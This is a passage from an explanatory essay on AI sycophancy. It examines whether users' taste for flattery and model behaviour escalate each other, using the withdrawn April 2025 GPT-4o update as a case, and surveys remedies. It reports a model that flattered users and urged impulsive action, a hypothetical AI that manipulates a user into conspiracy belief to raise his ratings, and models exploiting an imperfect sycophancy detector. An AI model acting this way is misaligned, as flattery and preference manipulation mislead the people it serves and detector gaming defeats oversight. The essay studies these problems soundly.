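When models are at the bliss point, the level of flattery users like best, a company that wants to please its users has no reason to add more unless that point moves. Flattery would keep escalating only if each extra percentage point raised the bliss point by more than one point. As an invented example, suppose people like a chatbot best when it flatters in 30% of its answers, and a company overshoots to 40%. If those ten extra points raise the bliss point by 12, to 42%, the company will raise flattery to 42%, then to about 44% and 47%. If they raise it by only 4, to 34%, users will find the chatbot too flattering,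 and the company will cut back to 34%, then to about 32%.

Satisfaction can stay level while tastes and models change together, as with the water fleas and their parasites, so contented users alone aren't evidence against a runaway. The two results together are. If the bliss point had been rising, then either companies followed it and models should have become more sycophantic since 2024, or companies held back and participants should have wanted more flattery than the baseline chatbot gave them. Neither seems to have happened, at least for the kinds of decision in the experiment. That makes a loop gain above one unlikely at present levels. It doesn't show that tastes are fixed, because a weaker loop could have raised flattery somewhat and then settled.

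The amount of flattery people like best may be higher when they want comfort. Someone who has just fallen out with her sister may want more agreement than someone working out a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were keenest to consult a chatbot about decisions that were complex or had a correct answer, and less keen to consult one about moral decisions.

A small average effect can also result from two groups with opposite tastes. Suppose extra sycophancy made 40% of people 10 points more likely to want the same chatbot again, and the other 60% 9 points less likely. Overall demand would fall by 1.4 points, almost exactly what the researchers measured. Some Reddit users in Noshin and colleagues' study valued ChatGPT's validation as an accessible form of therapy, while others worried that it encouraged people to cut off friends and family. Such opposing preferences partly cancel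 out when everyone gets the same default personality, but not when a chatbot adapts to each user.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company making a model too flattering. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday. After monitoring user feedback and internal data, the company concluded by Sunday that the model's behaviour wasn't good enough. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the updated model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

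The update that brought users' votes into training also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's early assessment was that they may have caused the problem in combination. It thought that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Working out how much the votes contributed would require results for a version with all the other changes but not the votes, and OpenAI's account gives none.

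OpenAI's small tests before release gave good results on measures such as users' votes, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' responses.

Several things could explain why users liked a model that the company had to withdraw within days, and none of them requires anyone's taste to have changed. Users may have enjoyed each answer but found repeated flattery tiresome. The test group may have been unrepresentative, or a minority of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users may have complained loudly enough to influence the company. The company may also have been more worried about safety than most users were.

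The withdrawal also ended any chance of observing the effects of longer use. A company could hardly justify a long randomised trial of a model it considers harmful, but it could run one with milder personality changes.

In the same account, OpenAI said that "AI and society have co-evolved" and that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This change in what people ask can produce more votes for agreeable answers even if nobody's taste has changed.

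### When users lost GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some as though they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

People who had spent months with a model known for flattery were upset when it went away, and there are several possible reasons. Their taste for flattery may have grown with use, as it would if users and models were escalating each other. Or they may have liked that style from the first day, in which case the protests show an old taste and a product that satisfied it. They may have become attached to a familiar voice, or had a way of working that the new model disrupted. Some may have thought that GPT-5 gave worse answers.

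People can become attached to a chatbot that isn't flattering or even friendly. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, even people who used a distant, formal version became sadder about losing their chatbot as the end approached. If OpenAI had given everyone a blunt model for a year and then removed it, there would probably have been protests too, though perhaps fewer.

The protesters were also self-selected, since people who were glad to see GPT-4o go, or hadn't noticed, had little reason to write about it. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives some idea of what a broader group might prefer, because its participants used GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 without knowing which. They found the newer model more useful and more enjoyable, and were more likely to want to use it again (see the table of ratings).

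The protesters may still have been right about their own preferences. Three minutes of short replies about investments would not show most of what they missed about GPT-4o, and GPT-5.2 came out later than the model they were complaining about. To learn whether GPT-4o had changed their taste, researchers would have needed to know what these users liked before using it, and to compare them with similar people who had used a plainer chatbot over the same months.

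## How does the answer change the remedy?

If people's liking for agreement is fixed, a company can measure how much it distorts training and correct for it. If tastes and models escalate each other, the distortion keeps growing, and the company also has to stop its own product from adding to it. If users grow resistant to flattery, that may solve part of the problem, though perhaps not for the users who most need help.

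### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues, who worked out how training amplifies a small bias, also derived a correction for it. They require the trained model to endorse users' false claims no more often than the starting model did. Many models meet this limit, including the starting model itself. They pick the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced, to keep as much as possible of what else the model would learn.

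Only one model fits that description. A company would get it by running ordinary training with a corrected score:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A \qquad\qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

As before, $A$ is 1 if an answer endorses the false claim and 0 if the answer corrects it. $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average multipliers that training applies to endorsements and corrections.

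In the example about muscle turning into fat, every endorsement scored 0.5 higher than every correction. The penalty $\lambda$ is therefore 0.5 at any pressure, and it keeps the share of endorsements at 20% instead of letting it rise to 65% at pressure 4. In the example where a few excellent corrections scored higher than everything else, the penalty is about 0.51 at pressure 1 but zero at pressure 3, where training already favours corrections. So a company that trains harder may need to recalculate the penalty. The penalty lowers the scores of all endorsements equally and doesn't change the scores of corrections, so a clear correction still scores higher than a muddled one.

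The penalty only prevents training from making sycophancy worse. If the starting model endorsed the claim 20% of the time, the trained model will still endorse it 20% of the time. In the small open models that Yang and colleagues studied, most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, so this penalty would have left it in place.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps the average endorsement rate steady across prompts with false claims. Suppose endorsements lead by 0.5 on one such prompt and by 0.1 on another, the endorsement rate starts at 20% on both, and the pressure is 4. A single penalty of about 0.35 keeps the average at 20%, but the rate rises to 31% on the first prompt and falls to 8% on the second.

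The method also needs a detector that can tell during training whether an answer endorses a false claim. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often only imply their views, and that neutrality is hard to tell from soft endorsement. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance by calling a false claim fascinating without fully agreeing with it. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose among several answers, but they haven't tested their own correction in full training. The correction also wouldn't help the woman with the unfinished short story, because she made no false claim.

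### Better votes

A company can also try to collect votes that favour agreement less. Preference datasets differ a lot in how much they favour it, so the choice of raters and instructions probably matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest more representative pools of raters and sampling for more diverse views. If Shapira and colleagues are right that people judge answers to their own prompts more leniently, having someone else judge those answers should also help.

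Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset of mostly valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to favour agreement in general. Suppose 80% of users' claims are valid, and the agreeable answer wins 70% of the comparisons about valid claims but only 45% of those about invalid ones. A reward model that can't tell the two kinds of claim apart will learn that agreement wins 65% of the time. If the company gives both kinds equal weight, the figure falls to 57.5%. The researchers recommend checking and reweighting the data by the validity of the claim, its subject and the user's openness to disagreement.

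Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing some human votes with written rules or AI judges. But the AI judges in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments also rewarded agreement when their rules emphasised supportiveness, so the rules would have to specify when to disagree.

### How long a correction lasts

If tastes are fixed, a good correction can last for years. A company would still need to adjust it for new models, new kinds of question and harder training, but the human bias it corrects for would stay the same size.

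If tastes change, the same correction can be too weak. In this invented example, a company keeps the penalty at 0.5 and trains from the same starting model at pressure 4.

| Raters' preference for the endorsement | Lead in score before the penalty | Share of answers that endorse the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 29% |
| 68% | 0.75 | 41% |

A successful correction should also reduce users' exposure to flattery, which could stop their tastes from shifting. The effect depends on the loop gain. In the two-line model of chatbots and users, suppose a company subtracts 0.10 from the trait in every round. With fixed tastes, flattery falls from 0.20 to 0.10. With a loop gain of 0.4, it settles at 0.17 instead of 0.33, a bigger improvement, because users who see less flattery also develop less of a taste for it. With a gain of 1.2, the correction only delays the rise, and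 flattery reaches 0.99 in round 6 instead of 1.00 in round 4.

In a runaway loop, subtracting a fixed amount of flattery is enough only if it removes nearly all of it, and even then rival chatbots could restart the growth, so the company has to weaken the loop between user tastes and model behaviour. If it halves the influence of taste on the model, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and flattery settles at 0.25.

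### Ways to weaken the loop

If user tastes and model behaviour escalate each other, the simplest way to weaken that loop is to give users' live feedback less weight in training. For example, OpenAI could have used the user votes that helped train the withdrawn GPT-4o update to find problems, without rewarding the model for getting upvotes. The drawback is that training would make less use of things users know and annotators don't, such as whether the advice worked.

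Another option is to use raters who have had little exposure to AI. No published study seems to have tested whether they favour flattery less, and such people are getting hard to find. They may also differ from users in other ways, and many would be poor judges of computer code. Someone new to a product may already have used other AI, and rating answers may also change people. In Chen and colleagues' study of Chatbot Arena, those who had already voted at least ten times were 2.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than other people judging the same pair of models in the same month, although frequent voters may have been choosier to begin with. These results concern the general quality of answers, not flattery.

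A company can also use the stored answers that reveal a change in taste to correct for it. If the preference for agreeable answers in the stored pairs rises from 62% to 65%, the rise corresponds to an extra 0.13 in the reward, which the company could subtract. Chen and colleagues caution that a company shouldn't remove every change, because people's needs may really have changed. They suggest reporting results against both the old standard and the current one.

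Delayed ratings should help if flattery loses its appeal with time, as relationship-seeking did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Participants in that trial rated the relationship-seeking chatbots no more helpful than the distant ones, and helpfulness ratings were steadier over the month. But asking about helpfulness may not be enough for sycophancy, since people in the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots consistently rated the flattering one as more helpful. It would be better to wait until literary agents have replied to a writer, then ask the writer how useful the chatbot's praise was.

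A delayed rating can mislead if flattery has changed the person giving it. Someone who has come to need praise may rate a flattering chatbot higher after six months than on the first day. Companies should therefore collect both early and late ratings and, where possible, ask users what happened as well as how they felt about it.

### Penalising changes in taste

A more ambitious approach is to predict how a product will change people's tastes and penalise that change during training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users of a recommender system, software that chooses which videos or posts to show people. They trained a model on records of what users saw and chose to predict how preferences would change under a new recommender. They compared the predicted preferences with two alternatives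 they considered fairly safe: users' initial preferences, and the preferences users would develop if the system showed them items at random.

A recommender trained to maximise engagement over time drove simulated users towards a narrow set of preferences that made their choices more predictable. Adding the two comparisons to its training goal kept users much closer to both alternatives. It also cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though a recommender that considered only the next choice scored just slightly higher, at 5.71. The researchers had designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would increase engagement, so the results show that the method can work but not how often companies would need it.

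It's hard to say what would replace the random recommender for a chatbot. Random answers would be useless, so a plain chatbot or no chatbot would be more sensible. A company could give some people a new version for two months and others the plain one, then delay the release if the first group's choices between stored answers shifted too far towards flattery.

Chatbots that adapt to each user need a separate check. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalisation usually treats a user's inferred current preferences as a fixed target. Even if a company removed every live user vote from training, its chatbot could therefore still follow one person's growing taste for praise.

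### What experience and warnings can do

Regular AI users in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* seemed better at discounting a chatbot's usual slant. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, the harm comes only from slant that users don't expect, so a sudden increase in flattery, as in the GPT-4o update, could mislead even experienced users.

In practice, a user who discounts a chatbot's flattery still can't recover the facts it leaves out. The more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment stated fewer facts and gave the right answer less often.

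Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether labels could replace experience. They had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label. Others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that it might do so and that such agreement had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

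The banner that mentioned only AI had no detectable effect. The other two reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to return to it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people felt just as understood, and neither warning significantly changed how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. The results are compatible with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt, so the warnings may have helped a little. If warnings lead fewer people to return to flattering products, they could also weaken companies' incentive to flatter, even if they do little for the people who stay.

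Training in how to use AI may not be enough either. In an experiment reported in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), 60 people ranked items for a survival task, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They did so before and after training in either general prompt writing or sycophancy. When users' mistakes carried over into the assistant's responses, its feedback got worse, and so did the final rankings. The paper concludes that training and AI literacy alone may be insufficient, with particular concern for less knowledgeable users. That makes sense, because people have to suspect a mistake before they can ask a chatbot to look for it. With only 60 participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from the training.

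Resistance therefore seems most likely to protect people who use AI often, know the subject and want to make a good decision. It may do much less for beginners, or for people who have come for comfort and don't want to examine the answer.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

A company that doesn't know whether tastes are changing can make two different mistakes.

| | Tastes are actually fixed | Tastes and models actually escalate each other |
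|---|---|---|
| The company assumes fixed tastes, corrects once and regularly recruits new raters from among its users | The correction keeps working, and new votes cover new topics and better models | New votes bring changed tastes into training, and flattery grows despite the correction |
| The company assumes a loop, relies on old judgments and little-exposed raters, and gives live votes little weight | Flattery stays under control, but the company pays more and learns less about what users need | The loop weakens, provided the old judgments come from before tastes changed |

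Recruiting new raters makes sense if human biases are fixed, but is harmful if user tastes and model behaviour escalate each other. Votes from 2023 are little help in teaching a model to answer questions about software released in 2026. But if two years of flattery have raised users' preference for agreement from 62% to 68%, a company that replaces its old votes will train its next model on the stronger preference. In the earlier example with a fixed penalty, this would raise the share of endorsements from 20% to 41%.

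Mistaking an escalating loop for a fixed bias is probably worse than the reverse, because flattery keeps growing, whereas the burden of unnecessary precautions stays roughly the same. The growth might also be hard to notice, because managers who see a little more flattery after each release could keep concluding that the penalty for it was slightly too small.

If users have grown tired of flattery, old votes overstate how much they like it, and a chatbot trained on those votes will flatter them more than they now want. Old votes are therefore safer to use for detecting changes in taste than as a permanent training target.

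### Whose preferences should count?

If the tests show that people like flattery more after a year with a chatbot, the company would have to choose whether to train on their old preferences or their new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this choice in mathematical form by letting an AI's actions change how a person values later actions.

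In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. If the AI maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each exposure, it will convert him once it can plan three steps ahead, even though he would never have wanted this before his conversion.

The researchers compared eight possible goals and found that each risked either undesirable influence or excessive caution. Five of the goals differ mainly in whose judgment counts.

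| Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Making her easier to please can pay off |
| The person at the end | Manipulation succeeds if she approves afterwards |
| The person at the start | Her old wishes bind her after she has good reason to change her mind |
| The person she would have become without the AI | The AI can't help her become wiser than that |
| Every version of her, all of whom must find the AI at least as good as no AI | Doing nothing may be the only option |

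Asking people again later doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because someone the AI has changed may say she wants to stay that way. The mathematics can't show whether the change was good, either. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. For example, a chatbot that teaches a user to appreciate blunt criticism also changes her taste.

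Keswani and colleagues argue that training should take account of legitimate changes in preference and perhaps ignore illegitimate ones. Telling them apart requires knowing why someone's preferences changed, which the researchers found hard to work out even from repeated choices by the same person. A user who now prefers gentler answers would cast the same votes whether she had discovered that the harsh ones were often wrong or had got used to praise.

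Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think we should aim to govern AI's influence on people, since AI can't avoid having any. They criticise the goal of satisfying every version of a person because an AI could always meet it by doing nothing. Instead, they would limit how an AI may change people. One limit requires that a person still endorse what happened when she looks back on it. That alone isn't enough, because someone won over by flattery might endorse it wholeheartedly, so they add other limits, including some on manipulation. They present the framework as a sketch, and a company would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

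Critics could call any such decision paternalistic, because a company would be deciding that adults don't really want the flattering chatbot they keep choosing. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI may resist what a user says she wants for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. AI companies are an awkward choice to define it, since they profit when people return.

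One reply is that a company influences users' tastes whatever it does, so training on their latest votes also shapes what they will come to want. I think this answers only part of the charge, because a company that can't avoid influencing people still isn't entitled to steer them wherever it thinks best. A stronger reply is that correcting a false claim usually serves what the user wanted. The writer asked about her story because she hoped to find an agent, and telling her about the dead brother respects that aim, even if she would have enjoyed praise more.

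This reply works less well for tone. Someone who asks for encouragement after a bereavement may know what she wants, and a company has little business overruling her. The company could let users choose how gentle the chatbot is while holding it to the same standard of accuracy at every setting. Some cases would still be hard. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, then changes her mind and asks for it, so the assistant has to overrule either her earlier choice or her later one.

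### What helps under every explanation

Some measures make sense whether users' taste for flattery is fixed, rising or falling. Companies can test each version for sycophancy before release, using questions for which they know what a good answer should include. They can ask raters separately whether an answer was accurate and whether they liked it, and keep a user's profile out of answers where it isn't relevant. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that chatbots offer several perspectives, or ask questions that help users think a situation through before the chatbot validates their view of it.

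Most of these measures could make chatbots colder if companies apply them carelessly. In human preference data, raters often favour agreement most when the user is right, so a penalty on all agreement would remove a lot of deserved support. Even a careful detector will make mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' AI grader matched the majority of human judges on about 92% of 299 answers. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 800 valid claims and 200 invalid ones, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of each group. The detector will penalise 180 cases of sycophancy and 80 of deserved agreement, so nearly a third of the penalties will be wrong.

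A company that tracked only inappropriate agreement would miss this damage, because a chatbot could improve its score by disagreeing with everyone. The company should also count how often the chatbot challenges valid claims or withholds deserved praise. Its tests need users who are right as well as users who are wrong, and some of those who are right should have lost confidence in good work. If the writer fixes page nine and the story is ready to send, the chatbot should tell her so.
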